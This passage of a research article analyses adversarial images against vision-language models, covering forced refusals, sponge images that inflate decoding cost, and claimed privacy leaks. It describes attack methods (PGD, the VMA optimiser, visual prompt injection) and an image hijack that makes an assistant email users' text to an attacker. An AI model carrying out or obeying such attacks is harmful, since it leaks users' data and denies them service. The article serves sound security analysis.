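# Adversarial images that leak private data, block service or inflate computing cost in vision-language models

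## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what the three attacks aim at

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and writes text in reply. Chatbots that answer questions about photos use VLMs, as do programs that read scanned invoices and software agents that operate a computer from screenshots. An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Most research on these images has looked at attacks that cause wrong answers. Attackers can have three other aims: to make the model disclose private information, to make it refuse or stall so that people get no service, and to make it write far more than the request needs, so that each request costs more.

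All three attacks rely on the same mechanism. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the image affects the choice of each token.

### From pixels to tokens

Most VLMs have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, a family of open models from Alibaba. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. A small network, usually called the projector, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them like extra words in the prompt.

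Qwen3-VL divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and its projector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one "visual token". An image of 896 × 896 pixels therefore has 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches and becomes 784 visual tokens, the figure given in *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well VLMs read long text from pictures. Other models, such as InternVL3 and Gemma-3, resize every image to one internal size, so every image produces the same number of visual tokens.

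Converting the question is simpler. Software splits it into tokens and looks up a vector for each. It then joins the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the visual tokens and the question into one sequence. From that sequence, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This loop ends when the software picks the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which is also in the vocabulary, or when the answer reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens the service allows for one request. The same loop produces refusals, which are also strings of tokens that were probable when picked.

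The model answers in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the whole input in one parallel pass and stores intermediate results for reuse. *A Matter of Stages* (2026), a study of serving costs, describes this pass as also producing the first token of the answer. During decoding, the model makes one more pass through the network for each further token.

Decoding takes more time and energy than prefill. Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, timed five small VLMs on a laptop graphics card and found that an extra output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an extra input token. Decoding is slower because it loads the model's weights from memory again for every token it produces, while prefill loads them once for all input tokens together. Decoding used 86 to 97% of the energy. In a test of two prompts on the same 40 images, one model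 wrote an average of 398 tokens when asked to describe the picture, but only 3, counting the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, when asked to name the main object in one word. The chip drew almost the same power both times, so the difference in energy came almost entirely from running time. These devices handled one request at a time. A data centre spreads the loading of weights over many simultaneous requests, so its ratios will differ.

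Prefill can still dominate when answers are short and images are large. *Modality Inflation* (2025) fixed the answer at 32 tokens and found that LLaVA-OneVision, which produces very many visual tokens, spent 278 milliseconds on prefill, about 8.5 times as long as InternVL3. But in the models described so far, the number of visual tokens depends at most on the image's dimensions. An attacker who only makes slight changes to pixel values cannot alter that number unless the model discards visual tokens according to their content, but can influence the length of the answer.

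### How an attacker alters the image

Suppose the attacker wants one particular answer, say a refusal ten tokens long. The model assigns that answer a probability, which is a product with one factor per token:

P(answer) = P(t₁ | image, question) × P(t₂ | image, question, t₁) × … × P(t₁₀ | image, question, t₁ … t₉)

If each factor were 0.01 on the clean photo, the product would be 10⁻²⁰, and the model would almost never give this refusal. If the attacker can raise every factor to 0.9, the product is about 0.35. The attacker tries to minimise the loss, which falls as this product rises and is usually its negative logarithm. Long targets are harder because even with every factor at 0.9, a 100-token answer has a probability below 0.00003. Consistent with this, *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attack becomes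 less effective as the target text gets longer. An attacker who wants a long answer can instead use a loss that penalises the EOS token, which requires no target text.

Every step from pixel to probability is a smooth calculation, so the attacker can work out the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, meaning how much the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent, repeats four steps:

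1. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient for every pixel value.
3. Move every value a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed too far from the original.

The last step enforces the perturbation budget, the limit on how far each pixel's color values may change. Papers usually write it as a fraction of the brightness range, which runs from 0 to 255, and 8/255 is a common choice. Under that budget, a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a blue value of 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255, where the scale stops. No value moves by more than about 3% of the range, and most viewers would notice nothing. But an image of 896 × 896 pixels has about 2.4 million such values, three per pixel, and the attacker can set each one separately so that their small effects add up.

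Plain projected gradient descent failed when Wang and colleagues used it to make LLaVA, an open VLM, write an exact sentence. They replaced the fixed steps with an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. They also expressed the pixel values through a smooth function that cannot leave the budget, so they didn't need to pull the values back. With those changes the attack worked on four open models, at budgets of 4, 8 and 16/255.

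An attacker can't adjust words in small steps, as they can pixels, because words are discrete. The image is therefore the more convenient input to attack, even when the attacker cares only about the model's text output.

The procedure requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Anyone has this access to a model whose weights are public. For closed services, white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case, the reason that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only what the service returns, which may be just the answer and the time it took. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes two options for such an attacker. The attacker can build the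 image on a different model and rely on transfer, meaning that the image also works on the target. Or the attacker can send many queries and adjust the image using the feedback, and response time alone may be enough feedback. Poor transfer is a weakness of many white-box attacks, and Wang and colleagues name it as the main limit on using their attack in the real world.

### Instructions written into the picture

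An attacker can also, without any mathematics, put instructions in the image as text, either in plain view or too faint for people to notice. This attack, called visual prompt injection, works because a VLM processes data and instructions together. A sentence in a screenshot becomes tokens in the same sequence as the user's question, so the model may follow it as if the user had written it.

The two kinds of attack fail under different conditions. An optimised image contains no readable message, and its effect depends on the model weights used to compute it. An injected instruction needs no gradients, but it works only if the model can read it and follows it. A search for text in the image may therefore catch an injected instruction but will find nothing in an optimised image. Some attacks combine the two. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues,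 2024) describes earlier work in which an optimised image made the model write the attacker's instruction in its answer. The instruction then stayed in the conversation and steered later replies.

### Three goals, and two meanings of "denial of service"

Security engineers distinguish three kinds of failure: loss of confidentiality (information reaches people who should not have it), loss of integrity (the system does something other than its job) and loss of availability (people cannot use the system when they need it). NIST's taxonomy uses the same three categories but calls the first "privacy". For generative models, it adds misuse, which covers jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden).

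Disclosure attacks target confidentiality. The data at risk may be in the model's training set, the system prompt, a document store connected to the model, or the user's own conversation. To disclose data, the attack needs a loss that rewards the model for revealing something the attacker does not know. A forced output, an answer whose wording the attacker chose in advance, does not meet this requirement, because an attacker who makes the model output a chosen phone number already knows that number. If the answer appears on someone else's screen, the attacker also needs exfiltration, a way to send the data somewhere the attacker can read it. NIST cites demonstrations in which a model sent a user's data in a request to a web address the attacker controlled.

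The other two goals concern availability, and researchers call both of them "denial of service". Wang and colleagues use the term for forced refusals, in which the model answers a harmless request with an apology, and treat images that delay the EOS token as a separate attack. Gu and colleagues use it for resource exhaustion, in which a request of ordinary size triggers so much computation that the service slows down or costs more to run. NIST's taxonomy includes both under availability, since both make the model useless to the person waiting.

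A forced refusal of a dozen tokens takes less computation than a proper answer, and it harms only the person who asked. An adversarial image that increases the computation a request needs, usually called a sponge image, may leave the beginning of the answer correct, but it harms whoever pays for the tokens and other customers of the same machine. A high rate of forced refusals is therefore not evidence that an attacker could overload a server. Forced refusal is also partly an attack on integrity, because the attacker achieves it by choosing what the model writes.

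### Where sponge examples came from

The idea is older than today's VLMs. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) started from the observation that two inputs of the same size can make a neural network use very different amounts of energy. Earlier research on attacks had concentrated on confidentiality and integrity, and Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, credit *Sponge Examples* with adding availability as a target.

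Shumailov and colleagues gave two reasons for the gap. One is the amount of text to process. A tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, turns "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens, but a single typing error makes it seven. A confusing input can also lead to a much longer output. The other reason is sparsity. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, and some chips save energy by skipping the zeros, so an input that leaves fewer zeros makes those chips use more energy.

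They searched in two ways for inputs that take a lot of energy or time to process. The first was a genetic algorithm, which started with a pool of random inputs, measured the energy or time each took, kept the tenth that took the most, and recombined and mutated them for the next round. The algorithm needs only these measurements, so it also works as a black-box attack. The second method used gradients to increase the network's internal values. They tried this only on images because text does not change smoothly.

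The attack affected language models most. With white-box access, it multiplied the energy a graphics card used for English-to-German translation by up to about 41. Sponge inputs built for one model and used on a different translation model raised energy and time only 1.6 to 3.3 times, an early sign of how much an attack can weaken when it is transferred. The team also attacked Microsoft's public translation service, using 50-character inputs and no knowledge of its internals. The response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The team reported the weakness to Microsoft.

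For image classifiers the effect was small from the start, and later work has found it to be even smaller. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) reproduced the loss of sparsity. On one standard network, the share of non-zero values rose from 59% for ordinary photos to 67% for sponge images, and to 71% for nearly blank images of a single colour. Fewer zeros do not necessarily mean that the model uses more energy, since ordinary graphics cards mostly do not skip zeros. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that measured at most about 3% more energy on the classifiers it tested and could not reproduce the original results.

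An attacker can only slightly increase the computation an image classifier uses, because the classifier makes one pass through the network and stops. A language model generates tokens until it produces an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so a longer answer takes more computation. A VLM's answer also has no fixed length, and an attacker can use gradients to adjust its input pixels, as with a classifier. Attacks on image-captioning models in 2022 and on VLMs in 2024 exploited this combination by delaying the EOS token.

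### Who the attacker can be

NIST separates attacks by the system's own user from attacks by a third party who controls something the system will read. The user uploads the image directly. The third party posts it on a website, emails it or puts it in a shared folder, and waits for an innocent user or a software agent to open it. This distinction doesn't determine how much the attacker knows about the model. A third party may well have white-box access if the victim uses an open model.

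A user who attacks the service can go after data that belongs to others, such as the system prompt, the training data or documents in a shared store. This attacker gains nothing by forcing a refusal, since that would only block the answer to their own question. A sponge image can make sense, depending on who pays. Shumailov and colleagues point out that providers who know their average costs can charge per query, in which case the provider bears the extra cost of an unusually expensive query. If the service charges by the token, the attacker pays. A user can also get a long answer by asking for one, so a sponge image is useful to them mainly where the service fixes or restricts the question but lets them choose the image.

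All three goals make sense for a third-party attacker. The private data now includes the victim's conversation, mail and files, although the attacker still needs a way to get them out. A sponge image costs the attacker nothing per request, because the victim or the victim's employer pays, and one posted image can affect everyone who opens it. A third party also has a motive to force refusals. Shao and colleagues imagine a company that posts subtly altered pictures on social media, which rival companies' models refuse to discuss while its own model answers normally. The rivals' customers would see only a chatbot refusing reasonable questions.

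The third party, however, has the harder technical job, because this attacker chooses only the image and cannot know what the victim will ask about it. Shao and colleagues therefore optimised each image against a list of stand-in questions, and if necessary against several models at once, averaging the loss over all the combinations. The attack then works only if the image transfers from the stand-in questions to the ones the victim actually asks.

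## What theory predicts about cost and leakage

An adversarial image can increase the computation a request requires only by changing something that affects the amount of computation, and it can disclose a secret only if the model's output depends on that secret. We can make predictions from both conditions without running an experiment.

### The cost of one request

A request costs a fixed amount for reading the input, plus a roughly constant amount for each token the model writes:

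cost ≈ F + c × N

Here F covers the vision encoder, prefill and other overhead, c is the cost of one decoding step, and N is the number of tokens in the answer. The cost can be time or energy, with different values of F and c for each. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for the energy of text-only language models. Zhan and colleagues fitted a version for VLMs that counts input tokens separately. For Gemma-3-4B, they found 0.74 milliseconds per input token, 12.46 per output token and 50 of overhead. With 300 input tokens, an answer of 100 tokens should take about 1.5 seconds and one of 1,000 tokens about 12.7 seconds. The second answer has ten times as many tokens but takes only 8.4 times as long, because F stays the same. Across 1,680 runs on five models, the formula predicted energy use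 with an average error of about 14%.

F matters much more when inputs are long and answers are short. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a small Llama model on a data-centre chip, processing 16 requests at a time with about 4,000 input tokens each. Increasing the output from 10 to 512 tokens made the answers 51 times as long but raised total energy only fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. Energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, so a provider that monitored only that measure would record an improvement while its electricity bill went up.

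The formula is linear, but the true computing cost rises faster than that. One reason is that during prefill, the model relates every input token to all the earlier ones. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in VLMs, therefore gives prefill cost one term that grows with the number of input tokens and another that grows with the square of that number. Large inputs therefore require much more computation, but this doesn't help an attacker who can only adjust pixel values.

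The other curve is in decoding. The store of intermediate results, called the key-value cache, grows with every token, and at each step the chip has to read the whole cache as well as the weights. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models*, estimate the time for step i as

time of step i ≈ (W + k × (input tokens + i)) / memory bandwidth

where W is the size of the weights and k is the cache needed per token. Adding up N such steps produces a term in N².

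A model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each has a W of 14 gigabytes. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, its k is about half a megabyte. After 600 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, the cache holds 5.6 gigabytes. The last step takes 37% longer than the first, and the whole answer takes 18% longer than the straight-line estimate. Many models shrink the cache by sharing entries between parts of the network. With eightfold sharing, the last step takes only 5% longer than the first.

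Batching makes the curve steeper because requests in a batch share the loading of weights but each has its own cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this cache can be larger than the weights at long contexts. Sixteen copies of the request above would need 89 gigabytes of cache if they shared no entries, and their last step would take over five times as long as their first.

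For single requests the straight line is a fair guide. Wang and colleagues list the length and running time of four models' answers about a photo of a cat on an armchair, before and after an attack that made each model write 10,000 tokens. These figures allow a rough check:

| Model | Growth in length | Growth in time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 135 times | 212 times |
| Phi-3 | 167 times | 143 times |
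| Qwen2-VL | 32 times | 44 times |
| DeepSeek-VL | 110 times | 101 times |

Delays measured from outside a service are less reliable. In *ChronoPatch* (2026), a black-box attack lengthened the answers of three commercial services by 38 to 82%, while the client's waiting time roughly doubled. The formula cannot produce that result, because the curvature is negligible for such small increases and time should grow no faster than length. The client's measured wait also includes network delays, time spent queued behind other users, and time spent generating any tokens that the service doesn't show.

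### The largest possible amplification

However good the attack, the answer cannot be longer than the output cap. The amplification factor for length therefore has a simple limit:

largest amplification = output cap / length of the clean answer

If the clean answer has 244 tokens, a cap of 1,024 tokens allows an amplification of 4.2, and a cap of 10,000 allows 41. If the clean answer has 25 tokens, a cap of 10,000 allows 400. If an attack always reaches the cap, an experimenter can increase the reported amplification tenfold without improving the attack, either by raising the cap or by asking a question with a shorter answer.

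The prompt can have an even larger effect. For the two prompts Zhan and colleagues compared, a cap of 1,024 tokens limits amplification to 2.6 times for the 398-token description and 341 times for the 3-token, one-word answer. The limits for time are lower because prefill took 1.8 seconds in both cases. At the speed they measured, a 1,024-token answer would take about 48 seconds, compared with 20 for the description and 1.9 for the one-word answer, so the limits are 2.4 and 26 times. A paper could therefore accurately report 341, 26 or 2.4 for the same model, photos and cap, depending on the prompt and whether it measured tokens or time.

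Gu and colleagues also conclude from their survey that when an attack runs to the limit, the factor mostly reflects how the operator configured the service. They cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had caps of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. They recommend that researchers report the clean baseline next to every factor and choose that baseline without looking at the attacked output.

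Ordinary photos also vary in how much energy they take to process. At a fixed image size, Zhan and colleagues found that a small model used 104 to 428 joules to describe a photo, mainly because busier scenes led to longer descriptions. A fourfold amplification is therefore about the same as the ratio between the highest and lowest energy use for ordinary photos, whereas a 40-fold amplification is far outside that range.

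### Work amplification and network flooding

Delaying the EOS token is an example of what Gu and colleagues call intermediate-work amplification. Many systems contain a stage where the amount of computation depends on how many items reach it, and that number depends on the content of the input. An attacker who increases the number adds computation without making the input larger. The items are output tokens in a VLM and candidate boxes in an object detector, where the software compares the boxes with one another to remove duplicates. One attack that Gu and colleagues describe raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000 without changing the image's size.

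A traditional denial-of-service attack floods a network with traffic until connections or bandwidth run out. Operators respond by limiting the number and size of requests each client may send. A sponge image passes both checks because it is a single request of normal size, but it uses up the model's computing time. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks on algorithms, in which a badly designed search pattern takes an enormous amount of time to process a short text. Their definition excludes flooding, oversized files and inputs that are naturally hard, such as a photo of a crowded street.

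More work in one stage doesn't slow the whole system by the same factor. If the stage normally takes a share f of the total time and the attack multiplies its cost by A, the total grows by

1 + f × (A − 1)

In the detector example, the number of boxes grew 188-fold, but the total time grew 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. For VLMs, f is the share of time spent decoding, which depends on the model and the image size. Decoding took 91% of the time in one of Zhan and colleagues' tests and 46% in another, where a different model read a much larger image. If an attack made the answers 4.2 times as long, the first request would take 3.9 times as long and the second 2.5 times as long. Whether the delay harms other users depends on queues and spare capacity.

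### What a leak requires

Counting an answer's tokens is enough to confirm that it is too long. A leak is harder to confirm because an answer containing a private address looks the same whether the model retrieved the address or the attacker supplied it.

A real leak needs a source of private data that can influence the model's output and a channel that carries the data to the attacker. The source can be the model's weights, the conversation, a connected store or tool, or the picture itself. The channel is often the model's answer, if the attacker can read it, but it can also be an email or a web request that a software agent sends.

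Patterns in network traffic can also leak information. Gu and colleagues describe attacks on servers where the model confirms several drafted tokens at once. Packet sizes revealed how many drafted tokens the model had accepted, which let an eavesdropper identify users' queries with over 90% accuracy.

A user who attacks a service has a way to receive leaked data, but there may be no private data within reach. When a third party plants an image, private data is usually within reach, but the attacker may have no way to receive it.

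In terms of probability, there is a leak if what the attacker can observe depends on the secret:

P(observation | secret = a) ≠ P(observation | secret = b)

for at least two possible secrets a and b, with everything else equal. A forced output that appears every time has the same probability whatever the secret is, so it carries no information about it. The formula also covers small leaks. If an image made the model refuse only when the first digit of an account number is even, each refusal would reveal one bit. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so the attacker would need at least 54 such yes-or-no answers to recover it.

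This suggests a practical check, the secret-swap test. The experimenter runs the attack, replaces the secret with another of the same length and format, and runs it again with the same image, question and settings. If the output doesn't change, the attack has not disclosed the secret. What needs replacing depends on the source:

| Source | Example of a secret | How to swap it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An address in the training data | Train a second model on data with a different address |
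| Conversation | A password the user typed earlier | Type a different password |
| Connected store or tool | A salary in a personnel file | Edit the file |
| The picture | An account number on a photographed letter | Change the number and leave the rest of the image alone |

The output can change even when nothing leaks, because models often pick tokens at random. The experimenter therefore has to switch the randomness off or repeat each run many times. A new secret can also disturb the attack, so that the model gives an ordinary answer that reveals nothing. A better test uses a dozen secrets and checks whether someone who reads only the outputs can match each one to its secret. The experimenter should also repeat the test with the clean image, because if the model still discloses the secret, the alteration isn't the cause.

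Secrets in the weights are the hardest to swap, because training a second model is expensive. Comparing existing models is a cheaper substitute. In examples that Wang and colleagues label "privacy breaches", four models from different developers respond to adversarial versions of a portrait with the same biography, word for word. Separately trained models are unlikely to have memorised a text identically. More likely, the attacker chose the text, which is how the paper's method works, and in that case the biography is a forced output.

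A VLM can also reveal personal facts without an attack. From an ordinary holiday photo, it may guess the city from a street sign, a person's religion from a necklace or their income from the furniture. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Tömekçe, Vero, Staab and Vechev on this kind of inference as an example of a privacy breach. Such inference can do real harm, but it relies on what the photo shows and on general knowledge, and anyone who has the photo can ask the model to do it. An adversarial image would disclose more only if the model normally refuses to guess and the alteration makes it answer. To show that, an experimenter would have to compare the guesses with the true facts, since wrong guesses disclose nothing about the person.

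### Are images a weaker point than text?

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that VLMs are more sensitive to changes in images than to changes in text. The proof compares two certified radii, which are distances within which no change to the input can change the output. To keep the proof simple, they consider only the first token of the answer.

The guarantee comes from a method called randomized smoothing, which runs the model many times on noisy copies of the input and takes the most common result. If one result wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input cannot overturn it. Suppose that the most common token appears with probability p_A and the second most common with probability p_B. For an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the radius is

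R_image = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For text, Wang and colleagues use a result by Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, where the noise consists of replacing words with synonyms, close ones more often than distant ones:

R_text = the larger of ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ω) and −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ω

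A larger ω means a stronger preference for close synonyms. Wang and colleagues conclude that R_image is always smaller than R_text, so a smaller change is enough to alter the output when it is made to the image rather than the text.

The inequality does not hold throughout the range they consider, which is 0.6 to 0.9 for p_A and 0.1 to 0.4 for p_B. With σ and ω both equal to 1, the formulas give:

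| p_A | p_B | R_image | R_text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.253 | 0.223 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.524 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.61 |

The first two rows contradict the claim. The proof doesn't account for them because a key step lets p_A approach 1 and p_B approach 0, which is outside the range. The third row agrees with the claim, but only for this value of σ. Doubling σ doubles R_image to 2.56 and reverses the order.

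The two radii also measure different things. R_image is a distance between pixel values, and it becomes 255 times as large if those values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1. R_text counts steps along a list of synonyms sorted by similarity. In an example from *Text-CRS*, replacing "good" with "excellent" is one step and replacing it with "admirable" is four. A text radius of 0.223 therefore allows no replacement, and a radius of 1.61 allows one word to change to its closest synonym. Pixel distances can't be converted into synonym steps, so it is unclear what it would mean for one radius to be smaller than the other.

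To connect the two scales, Wang and colleagues assume that the encoder is Lipschitz continuous with a constant L of at least 1. This means that the encoder's output moves at most L times as far as its input. They infer that a change is generally larger after encoding than before. But the assumption sets only an upper limit, so an encoder that halves every distance also satisfies it. Another problem is that the corollary makes the assumption about the text encoder, while the proof applies it to the image encoder.

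Even a correct comparison would have little bearing on a real VLM. The certificate covers the smoothed model, which takes a vote over many noisy runs, whereas a deployed VLM normally runs once per image. A certified radius is also only a minimum, so whichever has the smaller radius may still be more robust. The attacks also go far beyond these radii. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move an 896 × 896 pixel image by a total distance of about 49, while the largest R_image in the table is 1.28.

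The paper also quotes a different limit that supports the intuition better, although the proof does not use it. If every pixel value may change a little, the change that smoothing can certify shrinks with the square root of the number of values. For the same image, with σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certifiable change is at most about 1/255 per value. This limit applies to smoothing and does not prove that every model is so fragile.

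Wang and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, added random noise to the image, and recorded the average change in the output tokens' probabilities. Image noise changed them more. This is evidence about real models, but it has the same problem of scale, since stronger noise or more distant synonyms could change the result. Random noise also shows how a model reacts to a typical change rather than the worst-case change an attacker searches for. A fairer test would give an image attack and a text attack the same computation, have people confirm that both alterations are equally hard to notice, and compare how often each attack succeeds.

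## White-box experiments on forced disclosures and forced refusals

A successful white-box attack proves that an image with the desired effect exists within the perturbation budget, but not that someone without the weights could find it. The success rate also depends on what the experimenters count as success. Refusals are simple to score because an apology counts as one whatever the attacker knew beforehand, but a loose criterion for disclosures can count an invented biography as a leak.

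### How VMA forces a chosen answer

Wang and colleagues used one method, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), to force both disclosures and refusals. VMA searches for the image that makes a chosen answer most probable. They developed it after plain projected gradient descent failed on LLaVA.

They give two reasons for the failure. The first is that the probability of a sentence is a product of many factors, whereas a classifier produces a single set of probabilities, so small errors at each step can leave the search stuck at a poor solution. The second is that the projection back into the budget cuts pixel values off abruptly, which makes the gradient discontinuous.

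VMA avoids the cut by adjusting a different quantity. Each pixel value gets its own variable z, which can be any number, and a formula converts z into the pixel value:

pixel value = low + σ(z) × (high − low)

Low and high are the ends of the permitted range, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a red value of 120 and a budget of 8/255, low is 112 and high is 128. The red value stays at 120 if z is 0, rises to about 126.1 if z is 2, and rises to about 127.9 if z is 5. However large z gets, the value never passes 128, so it never has to be moved back into the permitted range.

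VMA updates z with Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. For every z, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the next step. Each pixel value therefore gets its own step size, which is smaller when its gradient keeps changing sign, because positive and negative gradients largely cancel out in the first average.

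The team tested this on every combination of five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences. VMA succeeded in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, with an average of about 90%.

Later results suggest that the fixed step size was a bigger problem than the projection. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared plain projected gradient descent with VMA at a budget of 16/255. Projected gradient descent produced the exact target text in 69% of cases on LLaVA-1.5, 93% on InternVL-2.5 and 27% on Qwen2.5-VL, while VMA reached 99%, 94% and 86%. With fixed-size steps, the loss fell normally at first but began to swing up and down after 100 to 200 steps, so the attack kept switching between success and failure. Their method stopped the swings by shrinking the steps during the search. They credit Adam with solving the same problem in VMA.

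### What the privacy experiment measured

For the privacy experiment, Wang and colleagues took 438 images from a benchmark called MLLMU-Bench and paired each with a prompt designed to draw out personal details. In the published examples, the prompt describes the picture as coming from someone else's social media and tells the model to protect the person's privacy. It then asks for the person's name, age and anecdotes. None of the four models gave an answer that counted as a breach when the images were clean. With adversarial images, most answers did:

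| Model | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 99.09% | 99.32% | 99.54% |
| Phi-3 | 95.43% | 100% | 99.32% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.38% | 98.17% | 99.54% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 70.78% | 99.54% | 99.54% |

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers as breaches or not. It received the image and the answer, with instructions to look for "any private or sensitive information that should not be disclosed". It did not receive the person's profile, so it could not check whether the details were true, and an answer with a made-up name and birthplace would count as a breach.

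The models are unlikely to have learned the details in training, given how the benchmark was made. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* to test unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. They used GPT-4o to write profiles of 500 fictional people and took the faces from a website that generates synthetic portraits. They also added 153 profiles of real celebrities.

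A model has no information about an invented person until someone trains it on that person's profile. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, on the profiles before testing how well they could make the models forget them. The VMA paper mentions no such training, and its four models came out before the benchmark appeared in October 2024. The paper also does not say how many of the 438 images show celebrities. A model might have some information about them, but most of it would be public anyway.

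In the secret-swap test, changing one invented woman's profile to place her in Oslo instead of Copenhagen would not change the output, because the models have never seen the profile and the target sentence would stay the same. Four separately trained models produced identical biographies, which fits this explanation. The experiment therefore demonstrates control of the output but gives no evidence of leakage. VMA cannot run without a target sentence, and Wang and colleagues do not say where they got theirs.

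Such control can still do harm, because an attacker could attach a false identity to a stranger's photo and a user might believe it. But this is a failure of integrity, like any other false answer.

A real test of disclosure would use models trained on the profiles and taught to withhold them. The attacker would force only a neutral opening, such as the first few words of a biography, and the model would supply the facts. The experimenter would then compare those facts with the profile and repeat the test on a model trained on different profiles. VMA can already work this way, since its jailbreaks force only the start of an answer and the model writes the harmful part.

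### Images that copy the user's own words

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024, first posted in 2023) describes an earlier attack that comes much closer to a leak. The target is a hypothetical personal assistant that reads web pages and can send email for the user. Such assistants act by writing commands in a fixed format, which ordinary software reads and carries out. In the "leak-context attack", an image makes the model write a command to email the user's text to the attacker.

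The target output is different for every user, because the body of the email has to contain whatever that user typed. The attacker therefore cannot optimise the image for one fixed sentence and has to make it work like an instruction to copy the user's text. Bailey and colleagues took a public collection of 52,000 requests, wrote out the email command that the model should produce for each one, and searched for a single image that made all these commands probable. They tested the image on 1,000 requests that they had not used in training.

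Their criterion for success was strict. The output had to be a valid command addressed to the attacker, with the user's complete text somewhere in the body. If the model got the command's name slightly wrong, the attempt failed, because the software would not have carried it out. The model was a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the team also trained images to produce one fixed sentence:

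| Perturbation budget | Fixed sentence | User's text in an email command |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 or 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The dip at 8/255 must come from the search, since any image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The fixed-sentence column also shows that projected gradient descent can work on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues used this method with steps that depended on the size of the gradient, and ran each search for up to 12 hours on a data-centre chip.

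This attack passes the secret-swap test by design. Each of the 1,000 test requests is a different secret, and an attempt succeeds only if the output contains that secret. The attacker doesn't know the text in advance and would receive it in the email. In another test, with five random photos as starting points and a different template for each, the average success rate was 90% at 32/255.

Making the model copy the user's text was harder than making it output a fixed sentence, especially when the attacker controlled only part of the picture, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. A patch in a fixed position covering about 7% of the image produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time, but produced the email command, which had to include the user's text, 4% of the time. With a patch covering about a fifth of the image, the email command succeeded 92% of the time. When the patch could appear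 anywhere, one covering about 80% of the image succeeded only 36% of the time.

The experiment tested only the model's output. The assistant was hypothetical, no software carried out the command, and the "private" text was an ordinary request from a public dataset. A real assistant might ask for confirmation before sending an email, and the attacker has to know the exact format of the assistant's commands. The model also copied only what the user had just typed, which is usually short. A mailbox or document store holds far more text, and the system would have to retrieve the right part before the model could leak it.

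Bailey and colleagues also compared images with text, letting the text attack add 32 freely chosen tokens to the user's request. The best text they found forced the fixed sentence 13.5% of the time and never produced a valid email command. Because both attacks searched for the worst case, this comparison is better evidence than tests with random noise and synonyms that images are the weaker point. But the gap may partly reflect how much harder it is to search over words, and a better text search could narrow it.

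An assistant may control other tools besides email. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists a 2023 paper by Fu, Wang and colleagues on using adversarial images to misuse a language model's tools. Since a tool command is text in a particular format, an attacker who can force exact text can force a command. But many harmful commands, such as deleting a calendar entry, disclose nothing. To leak data, the command has to include private data that the attacker did not supply, which is why the copied text matters so much in the email attack.

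### Reconstructing faces from the weights

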